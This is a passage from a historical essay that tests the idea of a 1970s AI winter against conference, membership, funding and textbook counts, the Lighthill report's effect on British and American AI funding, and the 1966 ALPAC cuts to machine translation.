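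SIGART's news gives some idea of who worked on AI outside the leading laboratories. In November 1973 Coles helped chair a session on AI at an engineering conference in Boston. The six papers came from the universities of Connecticut, Rhode Island and Massachusetts, the City University of New York, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. None came from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon or SRI. But the leading laboratories had trained many of the people who ran the wider field. Coles noted in SIGART's August 1973 newsletter that he, his associate editor, and SIGART's new and previous chairmen had all been students of Newell's at the same time, seven or eight years earlier.

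### Conference papers

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met every two years from 1969. McCarthy wrote that each of the first four meetings had several hundred participants, about half of them American. Nearly 1,000 people registered in 1977. McCarthy's figure is too vague to calculate a growth rate from, but the number of papers is easier to track. ML Anthology, an online archive of papers, lists the contents of each meeting from 1973 to 1979 (*IJCAI 1973*, *IJCAI 1975*, *IJCAI 1977* and *IJCAI 1979*).

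| Year | Place | Attendance | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Washington | Several hundred | No figure |
| 1971 | London | Several hundred | No figure |
| 1973 | Stanford | Several hundred | 85 |
| 1975 | Tbilisi, Soviet Union | Several hundred | 148 |
| 1977 | MIT | Nearly 1,000 | 235 |
| 1979 | Tokyo | No figure | 226 |

Attendance depended heavily on the location, because an American graduate student could get to MIT much more easily than to Tbilisi. The fairest comparison is between 1973 and 1977, when the conference met at two of the leading American laboratories. The number of papers almost tripled between those meetings, growing about 29 percent a year.

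The count of conference papers overstates the growth in research. The 1977 list includes about nine panel discussions, and some of the papers are summaries or brief reports. The organisers may also have had room for more papers or been less strict about which they accepted. But a conference paper is much better evidence of research than a subscription, because someone had to do the work it reports.

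The 1977 meeting is weaker evidence that AI was spreading to other laboratories. Pamela McCorduck, whom Haigh quotes, wrote that MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon dominated it and that other laboratories had fewer papers than she would have expected. Some of the growth may therefore have been at the laboratories that were supposed to be in the deepest trouble.

### Doctorates, textbooks and courses

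Doctorates seem a better measure than either, because a doctoral student spends years on research. The National Research Council searched a database of dissertations for AI and related fields and plotted the yearly counts from 1956 to 1995 alongside those for computer science as a whole. It published the counts only as curves, so they don't give a precise growth rate for the 1970s.

Even exact numbers would be hard to use, because doctorates lag behind funding. The Council writes that enrolments at the main AI centres grew rapidly in the first decade of ARPA's support, so many mid-1970s graduates had started well before the supposed winter. If cuts in 1974 and 1975 kept students out of AI, the shortage should have appeared in about 1980. A rise in doctorates in 1976 therefore can't rule out a collapse in funding in 1974. A dip in the early 1980s would be some evidence of a collapse, but the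 boom in commercial AI could also have caused the dip, because companies hired students before they finished.

Textbooks also lag, though by less. Haigh found seven, published in 1971 (two), 1973, 1974, 1975, 1976 and 1977, so four appeared in the first four years of the supposed winter. Before these books, lecturers had mostly taught from collections of articles. Publishers bring out textbooks when they expect enough students to buy them, so they presumably thought that AI courses had a future. But half of the eight authors worked at SRI when their books came out, and the publishers' optimism had no effect on SRI's robotics budget.

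New journals are similar evidence. *Artificial Intelligence* began in 1970 and *Cognitive Science* in 1977, giving researchers more places to publish. But a journal, like a textbook, takes a few years to organise, so its first issue is weak evidence of how well its contributors were doing at the time.

The ACM's model curricula show how AI's place in teaching changed. The 1968 version described 22 undergraduate courses, including one on "artificial intelligence and heuristic programming", which it recommended only for master's students and undergraduates concentrating on theory. It called the course "essentially descriptive" and said that lecturers might simply survey past achievements, which suggests that the committee did not think AI had many principles to teach. The 1978 version recommended an elective on AI's basic concepts and techniques, whose main topics included search and knowledge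 representation. It also put the AI language Lisp into a core course that all computer science students were supposed to take.

AI was still optional in 1978, so this was a modest promotion. A committee made the change, and Haigh warns that universities did not necessarily teach what the ACM recommended. He thinks middling universities followed the curricula most closely. If so, the change matters more for the wider field than for MIT or Stanford, which designed their own courses. It is evidence that AI's reputation among people who taught computer science did not collapse after 1973, but not of how many of them did AI research.

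### The name in print and a new association

Haigh also uses Google's Ngram counts, which show the phrase "artificial intelligence" becoming steadily more common in English between 1970 and 1980. The counts include hostile mentions, and critics published several books in those years. If a winter includes a fall in interest, though, even hostile mentions are some evidence against one, because people do not usually keep writing books attacking something that no longer interests anyone.

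Relabelling is a more serious problem, because some writers may have switched terms without changing what they worked on. While "artificial intelligence" became more common, "cybernetics" and "automata" became much rarer. Cybernetics, an older field, studied control and communication in animals and machines. Coles saw something similar in Boston in November 1973, at a five-hour symposium for the 25th anniversary of Norbert Wiener's book *Cybernetics*. When the audience could finally ask questions, most were about AI and went to Minsky. Coles wasn't sure whether people preferred AI or whether Minsky had benefited from speaking last.

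In 1979 AI researchers founded the AAAI, which later hosted the 1984 panel. Lee Erman, who chaired SIGART, explained that a special interest group needed the ACM's approval for its budgets, publications and conferences, and that a national scientific organisation needed more independence. These are the complaints of a group that had outgrown the ACM. But the AAAI's founding is weak evidence about the mid-1970s, because companies were already setting up AI groups again by 1979, and the founders may have been responding to the start of the next boom.

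### AI's share of computer science

Computer science grew very fast in the 1970s, so AI could have grown simply because the wider field did. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 in 1980–81, according to figures that Haigh quotes. The table compares this growth with AI's.

| What people counted | Start | End | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
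| SIGART members (Haigh) | About 620 in 1969 | 3,500 in 1978 | 21% |
| ACM members | 1969 | 1978 | Less than 5% |
| Bachelor's degrees in computer science | 2,388 in 1970–71 | 15,121 in 1980–81 | 20% |

The ACM's AI group, SIGART, grew much faster than the ACM as a whole. Haigh writes that one ACM member in eleven, or about 9 percent, belonged to SIGART in 1978, which implies that the ACM had about 38,500 members. The ACM had grown by less than half since 1969, so it must have had at least 25,700 members that year. SIGART's 620 or so members in 1969 therefore made up at most 2.4 percent of the ACM. This comparison may slightly exaggerate the change, since some SIGART members did not belong to the ACM.

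AI grew only as fast as the number of students. The ACM may have been a poor basis for comparison, because its own growth had begun to level off. Computer scientists also increasingly identified with their specialities, so the ACM's groups for graphics or databases could have grown just as fast as SIGART. Without those groups' membership figures, it is impossible to say whether AI grew faster than other parts of computer science.

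SIGART was large for a specialist group. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the society for people who study language with computers, shared much of its subject with AI. The linguist Paul Chapin (1982) recalled that a federation of computing societies had demanded that the association enrol 1,500 members. That would have tripled its size, so it had only about 500. SIGART had about seven times as many in 1978, so many of its members probably followed AI without doing research in it.

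AI probably grew at least as fast as computer science teaching, but much of its growth may have come from the expansion of computer science rather than from enthusiasm for AI. That expansion still helped AI researchers, because universities needed lecturers and paid them from teaching budgets. A young researcher could therefore make a career in AI without ARPA funding, though probably not one building robots.

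### Outside the English-speaking world

Haigh's counts are mostly American, and his phrase counts cover only English, which can be misleading. Haigh notes that South Korean researchers published more and more on AI, with growing funding, around 1990, when the English-speaking world was entering an undisputed AI winter. The evidence from other countries in the 1970s is patchy, but none of it points to a decline.

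Japan spent the most, as far as anyone knows. In June 1973 the journalist Allen Hammond reported in *Science* that Japan had launched a $115 million effort on automated manufacturing in 1971. This was probably the government's Pattern Information Processing System, which began that year and aimed to build machines that could recognise printed characters, pictures, objects and speech. Spread evenly over ten years, the money would have come to $11.5 million a year. Hammond put the combined AI spending of ARPA and the National Science Foundation at about $6 million a year. The comparison is rough, since most of the Japanese money paid for engineering that many Americans would not have called AI.

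American researchers were following Japanese work. dblp's *SIGART Newsletter, Volume 39* lists a five-page report on Japanese robot research in the April 1973 issue. In 1977, Japanese researchers brought papers to the conference at MIT on assembling electronic chips, controlling two robot arms at once and understanding a simple cartoon film. Japanese authors wrote many of the 226 papers at the 1979 conference in Tokyo.

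The Soviet Union was interested enough in AI to bid for the 1975 conference. McCarthy recorded that the committee chose the Soviet bid with eight votes, against three for Japan and one for West Germany. The topics of Soviet papers included robot hand-eye coordination and question-answering systems. Hosting a conference also brought prestige, so the bid is weak evidence of how much funding Soviet laboratories received.

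AI research in western Europe was becoming better organised. SIGART's newsletter described an AI group in Marseille in 1973. At the 1977 conference, six researchers from France, Sweden, West Germany and Italy reported on their countries' work in *Artificial Intelligence in Western Europe* (Pitrat, Sandewall and colleagues, 1977), which takes up 15 pages of the proceedings. In July 1978 researchers met in Hamburg for a European AI conference, whose papers are listed in dblp under *3rd AISB/GI (ECAI) 1978*.

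AI research outside the United States counts against any claim that interest in AI fell worldwide after 1973. It does not contradict the standard story about ARPA, because a laboratory in Marseille could not replace a grant at Stanford. Some of the growth in the conferences may also have come from abroad. McCarthy's estimate that half the participants were American applied only up to 1975, and nobody seems to have calculated the American share of the papers in 1977.

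### Could the number of researchers have fallen?

Onlookers could have inflated SIGART's membership while the American AI community shrank, but only if their share of the group rose sharply. Suppose four in five of its 1,241 members in 1973, or about 990 people, did AI research. For that number to have fallen by 1978, researchers would have had to make up less than 28 percent of its 3,500 members, and onlookers would have gone from a fifth of the group to nearly three-quarters in five years. Starting from Coles's figure of 1,831 members, the onlookers' share would have gone from a fifth to more than 58 percent.

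A change like that is possible, since AI attracted plenty of publicity, but it would not explain why the number of conference papers also almost tripled, because onlookers do not write them. If the number of researchers had fallen sharply, the organisers of IJCAI would have had to become far less selective over the same few years, or foreigners would have had to write nearly all of the additional papers. Publishers would also have had to misjudge the demand for textbooks. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but it is unlikely that all of them were true at once.

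The delay between funding and its effects is harder to dismiss, because it affects nearly all the counts. A cut in 1975 might not have reduced the number of researchers until the early 1980s, when the commercial boom was bringing so many new people into AI that nobody would have noticed.

The growth of computer science also affects most of the counts. None of the counts separates full-time AI researchers from lecturers who worked on AI only in the summer, so an influx of lecturers could have raised the totals even while full-time research groups were losing staff. It is therefore very unlikely that the number of people involved in AI fell overall, but the amount of paid research time may have fallen.

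### How much money there was for each member

A research community can grow while its members complain about money. Hammond's article offers a starting point for estimating the community's size. He wrote that ARPA supplied about $4.5 million a year for AI in 1973 and the National Science Foundation another $1.5 million.

His figure of $4.5 million for ARPA probably leaves out speech research. ARPA had planned to spend $3 million a year on its speech programme, and McCarthy's laboratory alone had a budget of $1.25 million in 1973–74. If the $4.5 million covered both, only $250,000 would have been left for all of ARPA's other AI work at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and SRI. The figure is believable for AI without speech, and it fits Licklider's later estimate of more than $50 million over more than ten years.

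If the two agencies' combined spending stayed at $6 million from 1973 to 1978, it lost about a third of its purchasing power, because US consumer prices rose by about 47 percent (from an average index of 44.4 to 65.2). Over the same period, SIGART's membership grew from 1,241 to 3,500.

| | 1973 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, nominal | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Budget, in 1973 prices | $6.0 million | $4.1 million |
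| SIGART members | 1,241 | 3,500 |
| Real money per member, in 1973 prices | $4,835 | $1,167 |

Real funding per member falls by 76 percent, even without a cut in the nominal budget. To prevent this, the agencies would have had to spend almost $25 million in 1978, more than four times as much as in 1973.

The calculation assumes that the budget stayed level, which nobody has established, and it leaves out funding from the National Institutes of Health, NASA, the Navy and companies. It adjusts for inflation using consumer prices, although computing was getting cheaper. Its most doubtful assumption is that SIGART's membership measures how many people wanted grants, because many members wanted only a newsletter. The next table keeps the budget level and varies the number of people who wanted grants.

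| Growth in the number of people seeking grants, 1973–1978 | Fall in real money per person |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 91%, as for SIGART if Coles's count is right | 64% |
| 182%, as for SIGART if Haigh's count is right | 76% |

Even with no new applicants, inflation would have reduced what a level budget could buy by about a third by 1978. If the number of applicants had grown only half as much as Coles's count implies, a level budget would still have provided over 50 percent less per applicant, after inflation.

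These figures are averages, and agencies did not divide the money equally. Hammond wrote that most of ARPA's money went to a few large centres, while the National Science Foundation paid for smaller and more widespread projects. A large centre whose grant stayed level would have lost about a third of its buying power, however many people joined SIGART. The newcomers mostly had to compete for the Foundation's $1.5 million, which would have paid for about fifty grants of $30,000 in 1973. By 1978 an equivalent grant would have cost about $44,000, so the same budget would have paid for only 34. The Foundation's spending on AI seems to have grown in those years, so it probably funded more than that, but it would have needed to fund about 140 grants to keep up with SIGART's membership.

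## The Lighthill report and the British cuts

The case for an AI winter in the 1970s is strongest in Britain. In 1973 the Science Research Council (SRC), the main sponsor of research at British universities, published a survey of AI by James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had never worked in the field. He thought the central part of AI was failing. British researchers lost grants and standing, and many went abroad. British AI survived on a smaller scale, although some accounts say the survey completely dismantled it. The same accounts say the survey then turned the American government against the field, but its effect there is hard to separate from pressures that already existed in Washington.

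### Why the council wanted a survey

Brian Flowers, the physicist who chaired the SRC, asked for the survey, though writers often say that Parliament commissioned it. The council published it with replies from four scientists, in a volume reprinted online as *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill wrote there that the council was receiving more and more AI grant applications from several disciplines and wanted an outsider's general view of the field. He offered only a lay person's impressions after two months of reading, letters and conversations.

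In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) used Lighthill's papers to trace the report's commissioning. Flowers was writing to Lighthill by September 1971. Lighthill later estimated that he had spent 39 full days on the job, and he charged £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all.

Edinburgh and Sussex had the two main British AI groups. Edinburgh had asked the council for a PDP-10, an expensive American computer that most American AI researchers used. According to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, Sussex also wanted money for American hardware, and the council seems to have worried about the cost. Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, argued that the computer mattered less than the programs American laboratories had written for it. British researchers could not easily use those programs on British computers.

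Edinburgh was also an unhappy place. The psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins had moved there in 1967 to work with Michie. Gregory left in 1970, and the others fell out over who should take on his administrative work and who should get computer time. The university considered giving Longuet-Higgins's group a department of its own.

*Lighthill 17 years on* (Michie, 1990) gives a more suspicious account of how the report was commissioned. The SRC's own Computing Science Committee had reviewed the subject and singled out machine intelligence for more support. According to Michie, Flowers read a draft of the review and then, on his own authority, asked Lighthill for another opinion. If that order is right, Flowers must have seen a very early draft, because the council did not publish the review until June 1972.

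Michie had lost a great deal because of the survey, so he was not a neutral witness. But the review did exist, and Lighthill himself mentioned it. Flowers may also have had a legitimate reason to look further. Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at the same university as Michie, thought the review made a poor case for machine intelligence and called its list of topics "an unlikely assortment of subjects".

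### Automation, the nervous system and the bridge

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A, for advanced automation, covered machines that replaced people in particular tasks, such as reading print, assembling products or working out the structure of chemicals. Category C covered computer-based studies of the central nervous system, including models of vision, memory and language. The B in category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". It included machines that coordinated a camera and a mechanical hand, as well as chess programs, programs that conversed in English and general problem solvers.

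Lighthill thought that researchers in category A had more in common with control engineers, and those in category C with psychologists and biologists, than the two groups had with each other. AI was therefore a single field only if something useful connected them. Category B was supposed to be that bridge, producing general principles of intelligence that both groups could use.

Lighthill thought it had failed. Programs worked when their authors supplied detailed human knowledge about a narrow subject, but general-purpose programs ran into the combinatorial explosion. He used chess as a test because computer companies wanted a spectacular win and had spent heavily on the game. After about 25 years of work, the best programs played like a good English county club player. That skill came mostly from the people who had written the formula for judging a position, while the computer contributed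 speed and reliability.

Lighthill expected AI to split over the next 25 years. Automation research would become part of engineering, and the study of the nervous system would become part of psychology and neurobiology. Research meant to bridge the two would lose prestige and then funding.

Lighthill criticised parts of category A as harshly as he criticised robots, so it is too simple to say that he approved of A and C and condemned B. He wrote that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and that machine translation was the most notorious disappointment of all. He liked DENDRAL because its developers had studied the chemistry carefully, and he approved of a £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly. In category C he favoured psychologists who knew their experimental data and had learned to build computer models of it.

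Lighthill even admired Winograd's SHRDLU, which he considered a kind of robot, and called the thesis a pleasure to read. But SHRDLU needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the same methods to fail on a wider subject.

Other passages made it easier for his critics to dismiss him. Lighthill tentatively suggested that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of his work.

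Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and he wrote that the published version left out all his specific comments on British research. The published text therefore does not show which British grants, if any, he wanted the council to stop.

### The replies

Sutherland wrote the fullest printed reply. He argued that B should stand for "basic" research, which aimed to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. He thought that nearly all the important ideas in AI had come from this work, including programming languages that people in A and C now used, and that supporting A alone would be a disaster.

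He was much less flattering about Britain, where he saw little first-class basic work and thought much of the work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He did not think the SRC could usefully spend a large sum, such as £1 million, straight away, because there were too few good people to fund. He recommended providing a PDP-10 computer, supporting a few able individuals generously, and sending young researchers to America on the understanding that they would come back.

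Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill. He thought that "artificial intelligence" was a bad label for a mixed group of activities, and that refusing money to everything called AI would be as wrong as giving it privileged treatment. Longuet-Higgins agreed too, except that he wanted more attention to the mind's software and less to the brain's hardware. He suggested calling this work "cognitive science".

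Michie complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans. McCarthy, Minsky and Nilsson appeared in the list of people who had helped, but only because Lighthill had read their papers. Michie also compared a robot to a wind tunnel. Engineers build wind tunnels to test aerodynamic theories, and nobody would call a wind tunnel the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds.

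His complaints about the visit to Edinburgh changed over the years. In 1973 he implied that Lighthill had not asked to see the robotics work. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the robot but had not wanted anyone to operate or explain it.

In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill and three defenders of AI: Michie, Gregory and McCarthy. As McCarthy remembered it, he pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence in fluids for a century without fully understanding it. Fluids were Lighthill's own speciality, but he replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. The BBC left the exchange out of the broadcast.

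### Did the council want to stop Michie?

Lighthill's remark about turbulence fits Agar's argument that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre. According to an obituary, he once delayed a founding paper on aircraft noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. In 1977 he gave a lecture on the gap between examination questions and real-world problems. If Agar is right, Lighthill had no special grudge against AI and would have been just as hard on any subject whose researchers chose their own puzzles.

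This explains much of the survey, but it fits Edinburgh less well. James Fleck, whose 1982 study of AI is one of Agar's sources, wrote that Michie liked big projects with possible industrial uses and had helped start a company to sell his department's software. Edinburgh's robot, FREDDY, could assemble objects, and Lighthill thought automated assembly was one of the most promising parts of category A, so by his own test there was a fair case for placing FREDDY there.

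Agar also noticed that Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field in 1964, with two large areas joined by a bridge labelled with a question mark. The resemblance is so close that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his scheme from it, directly or indirectly.

Agar also found that the survey was less independent than it looked, because the SRC steered Lighthill at the start. Haigh goes further and writes that the council wanted the survey in order to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

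Some evidence supports Haigh's version. According to Michie, the council ended the FREDDY project in February 1973, two months before it published the survey that supposedly explained the decision. The comments that Lighthill removed before publication were about British work, much of which was done at Edinburgh. In 1982 Lighthill told the council's chairman that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", and added with evident satisfaction that Michie had moved to the sidelines.

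None of this shows what Flowers intended in 1971. The council had been reading the survey privately since 1972, so it could act on it before publication. Lighthill may have been pleased in 1982 by a result that nobody had planned. An official who doesn't want to buy an expensive American computer may not have decided to take away a laboratory's existing grants.

The documents therefore support Agar's more limited claim that Flowers's council had a view before Lighthill started and let him know it. Haigh's statement is a plausible guess about why, and the quarrels at Edinburgh make it more plausible, but evidence that the council steered Lighthill does not prove there was a plan to close one man's laboratory.

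### What British AI lost

Historians have no yearly totals for British grants and posts, so they have to judge the damage from what happened to particular groups. Edinburgh had four such groups in the early 1970s. Michie's department alone listed nearly 80 papers, books and theses for 1968 to 1973. Longuet-Higgins ran a unit for theoretical psychology, Bernard Meltzer a department of computational logic, and Jim Howe a laboratory that continued work Gregory had started.

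Michie's group suffered most. He described a "wholesale shut-down" in which trained AI scientists lost their jobs and equipment, and wrote that most of them found places overseas. The best people found it easiest to leave, so the loss was greater than a count of those who left would show. Sutherland had wanted young researchers to go to America and return, but after the cuts, those who left had little to return to.

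Bushell likewise writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. The overview to the online reprint of the symposium describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among academics and within the SRC, which lasted almost a decade. Howe used almost the same words in 1994, so the two judgements may not be independent.

Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, offers a good explanation of how a survey without recommendations could do so much harm. Martin Lam, a civil servant, had sat on a government research board at about the time he was called for jury service. In his view, the members of both groups were conscientious but didn't know what to think, and were grateful to anyone with a strong opinion. Most people in the scientific establishment had never read Lighthill's report, but they knew that he was against AI. Lam thought this reputation did more damage than anything Lighthill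 had written.

The popular story that the survey led to the complete dismantling of British AI is nearly self-contradictory. It includes the detail that research continued only at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex, and Edinburgh and Sussex had been the two main centres before the cuts.

The careers of individual researchers support the same conclusion. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974 and did important work there on computer vision. He was safer than most because the Royal Society funded his professorship from 1968 until he retired in 1988. Michie himself credits Meltzer's department with starting the worldwide development of logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws the conclusions. Michie kept a university post until he took early retirement in 1982. It is harder to say how Essex fared.

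In October 1982 Needham and another Cambridge mathematician, Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, advised the council on AI again. They recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. After nine lean years, Edinburgh evidently still had an AI group that was worth building on but needed help.

Funding had begun to return by then. In September 1982 the research council held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", and its findings became part of the Alvey programme, the government's large computing effort, which began in 1983. Lam thinks the revival was mainly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. According to Michie, officials were so aware of Lighthill's verdict that they carefully avoided saying "artificial intelligence", and subjects that did not fit the label "intelligent knowledge-based systems", such as machine learning, still had trouble getting support.

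In Britain, the field's reputation clearly fell, funding for basic work fell by an unknown amount, and at least one strong group broke up. That is enough to call it a winter, though much of the field survived. Michie used the phrase in 1990, four years before Howe, and he too was referring to events in Britain. He thought the winter might only then be ending.

Britain also accounted for only a small share of AI research. In his reply to Lighthill, Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the British one. By that estimate, closing every British group in 1973 would have reduced the two countries' combined effort by less than 5 percent. The British cuts could have greatly reduced the world total only if they had spread to other countries.

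### Did the cuts spread to America?

The National Research Council believes that Lighthill's survey was partly why ARPA moved money out of robotics and towards military work. In its account, the survey led the Defense Department to set up the American Study Group, and the two reviews then led ARPA to make the change. The Council relies on Fleck for this last step. Fleck also thought that Lighthill had sharpened the focus of AI research.

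The Council's own notes include a dissenting view from Saul Amarel, who led AI research at Rutgers. He said of the survey in 1988 that "it didn't affect this country". Amarel was well placed to know because he was one of ARPA's contractors, but his group worked on subjects such as medicine. A researcher who wanted to build robots at SRI might have answered differently.

Haigh thinks the connection is unclear. The order of events helps to narrow it down.

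| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1969 | IPTO gives AI its own budget line, and Congress passes the Mansfield Amendment |
| About 1972 | ARPA's director complains that AI projects never come to an end, as Feigenbaum remembered it |
| June 1972 | The newsletter of a meeting in Scotland that involved ARPA, SRI and MIT prints a letter from Lighthill |
| July 1972 | Lighthill dates his survey |
| February 1973 | The SRC ends Edinburgh's FREDDY project |
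| April 1973 | The SRC publishes the survey |
| May and June 1973 | Researchers from SRI, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California write to Flowers |
| After the survey, exact date unknown | The American Study Group assesses ARPA's AI programme, and ARPA moves money out of robotics |
| April 1975 | Licklider explains ARPA's new policy without mentioning Lighthill |

Lighthill cannot have caused the changes of 1969, which came two years before Flowers wrote to him. The complaint of about 1972 probably also came too early for him to have caused it, though Feigenbaum gives only an approximate date.

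The panel and the loss of robotics money came after the survey, so they could have been effects of it. People from ARPA and SRI were in touch with the Edinburgh groups and could have heard about Lighthill's inquiry almost a year before he published. But the Defense Department had good reason to review its AI programme without him, because it had to justify the budget every year.

Comparing what Lighthill attacked with what ARPA cut is a better test of his influence on ARPA than dates alone. He was hardest on robots, and robotics lost funding, which supports the Council. But he also thought that money for speech recognition had been wasted, and ARPA kept its speech programme going until 1976, as planned. He recommended models of the brain and mind, but there is no sign that ARPA sought these. It wanted help with sonar, Morse code and command centres. Lighthill and ARPA did agree on some points,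 such as preferring programs with a definite use, but ARPA had been moving that way since 1969.

Lighthill himself also distinguished Britain from America. He wrote that scientists funded by the military, as in America, tended to avoid public disagreement in the hope of more funds for everyone. He thought a poorer country like Britain could not take this approach, so he was airing the disagreement there. He was advising a civilian council about a small budget and made no recommendations for the Pentagon.

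The survey most likely affected the timing of the American review and gave officials who already doubted robotics a distinguished scientist to quote. It is much less likely to have caused the general move towards military applications, which would probably have happened even if Flowers had never written to Lighthill. The records of the American Study Group might show how much weight its members gave Lighthill.

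Some Americans thought the survey was worth fighting. Nils Nilsson and ten others wrote to Flowers in May 1973, and Charles Rosen, who had founded SRI's AI group, wrote two weeks later. SRI's researchers had invested heavily in robots, so they had good reason to worry when a famous mathematician said that building robots led nowhere.

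## Earlier cuts to machine translation and neural networks

Lighthill called machine translation the most notorious disappointment, but American sponsors had stopped funding most of it seven years before he published. Research on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following programmed rules, had also shrunk badly by the time his report appeared. Later writers often count both declines towards the first AI winter, but they began in the 1960s, mostly for reasons specific to each field.

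### Who paid for machine translation

American agencies wanted to read Soviet science quickly. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 selected Russian sentences using a 250-word vocabulary, and large-scale federal support followed. In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting for all the sponsors, asked the National Academy of Sciences to form an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), lists what each sponsor had paid in an appendix.

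| Sponsor | Amount up to 1965 |
|---|---|
| Air Force | $9.6 million |
| National Science Foundation | $6.6 million |
| Army | $1.3 million |
| Central Intelligence Agency | $1.3 million |
| Navy | $1.0 million |
| Total | $19.8 million |

Later writers usually give the total as $20 million. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a close study of the committee's report, thinks that American research on machine translation received closer to $12–13 million. He leaves out the conferences, the committee's own costs, a grant to a British group and $1.4 million for linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania. He also suspects that up to two-thirds of the Air Force's money went to developing computer equipment.

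Even so, machine translation was a large field for its time. The committee's lists add up to about $4.1 million for fiscal 1964, close to the $4.5 million that Hammond reported for ARPA's AI spending in 1973. But spending was unusually high in 1964. The three armed services spent $2.4 million on machine translation in fiscal 1964 and only $1.0 million in 1965, the year before the committee published anything. The Air Force had already cut its spending once, from $1.5 million in 1959 to less than $600,000 in 1962.

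### What the committee compared

John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who later opposed ARPA's speech programme, chaired the committee. Two of the other members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. The committee considered only what the American government needed, which was mostly English translations of Russian documents.

They compared human translations with raw machine output and with "postedited" output, which a person had corrected. In one study they used, scientists read the same Russian documents in all three forms. The table shows how much worse the readers did with the raw and postedited versions than with the human translation.

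| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, postedited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, postedited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Machine translation was also slow, because people had to edit and print the output. The Air Force's system took an average of 109 days to deliver a document. Outside translators took 65 days plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words, or 78 days for a 10,000-word document.

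The cost comparison was shakier. Human translation cost the government between $9 and $66 per 1,000 words. Raw machine output could be cheaper to produce, but it took longer to read, so the case for human translation grew stronger as a document had more readers. According to Hutchins, the committee put the break-even point at 20 readers, assuming that raw output took twice as long to read. But the study in the table found that it took only 21 percent longer. By the same arithmetic, that would move the break-even point to about 95 readers, and few technical translations had that many. However, this calculation does not account for readers misunderstanding the document.

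The committee's best argument was that there was little demand for more translators. The government's employment service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time one. "There is no emergency in the field of translation," the committee wrote. Unlike most of the AI research that ARPA paid for, machine translation had to compete with a cheap service that already worked.

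Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor, but he thinks one comparison was unfair. The committee printed recent output from four systems next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that the 1954 sentences were easier to read. The demonstration program translated only sentences chosen for it, while the newer systems were translating an ordinary article about space biology, and two of them were still experimental.

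The committee wanted some research on language and computers to continue. A reviewing committee feared that sponsors would read the report as a call to end all of it, so in 1966 Pierce added a statement on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. He asked for $2.5–3 million a year, preferably from the National Science Foundation, for four or five centres. That was more than the roughly $2 million a year the agencies had been spending on machine translation.

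### What was left after 1966

The committee's yearly figures stop in 1965, and nobody seems to have compiled any for later years, so this section uses the number of projects instead. Alt (1960), in *The Outlook for Machine Translation*, counted about a dozen in the United States. Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee's findings in *Science*, found only a few left and named three, at the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA.

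Part of that decline came before the report. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown's federal money stopped in 1963. Nelson still listed Georgetown four years later, so he may have counted work that had no grant. Other projects continued after the report, Wayne State University's until 1972 and Texas's until 1975.

Still, most people in the field blamed the committee. Troike (1976) wrote in *The Future of MT* that the report had led to the "virtual elimination" of government support for research. He thought the report's conclusion was not strictly justified, but called the cut timely because existing programmes had largely run out of ideas that the computers of the day could handle.

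The agencies went on using the systems they had. Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Air Force were still producing machine translations in 1976, and scientists at Oak Ridge had preferred them when given a choice. Slocum (1984) found companies selling systems based on the technology the committee had condemned. One of the four systems in the committee's samples was a forerunner of Systran, which became a well-known commercial product. Its developer, Peter Toma, had left Georgetown in 1962. Research also continued in Europe and Japan, and in the later 1970s a Canadian system called Météo began translating public weather forecasts from English into French.

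### Was machine translation part of AI?

At the time, machine translation was more a neighbouring field than a part of AI. ARPA, the main sponsor of AI, is not listed among the sponsors of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The National Science Foundation paid for separate conferences on machine translation, at MIT in 1956 and at Wayne State from 1960. Hutchins describes only one of the committee's members, Alan Perlis of Carnegie, as an AI researcher.

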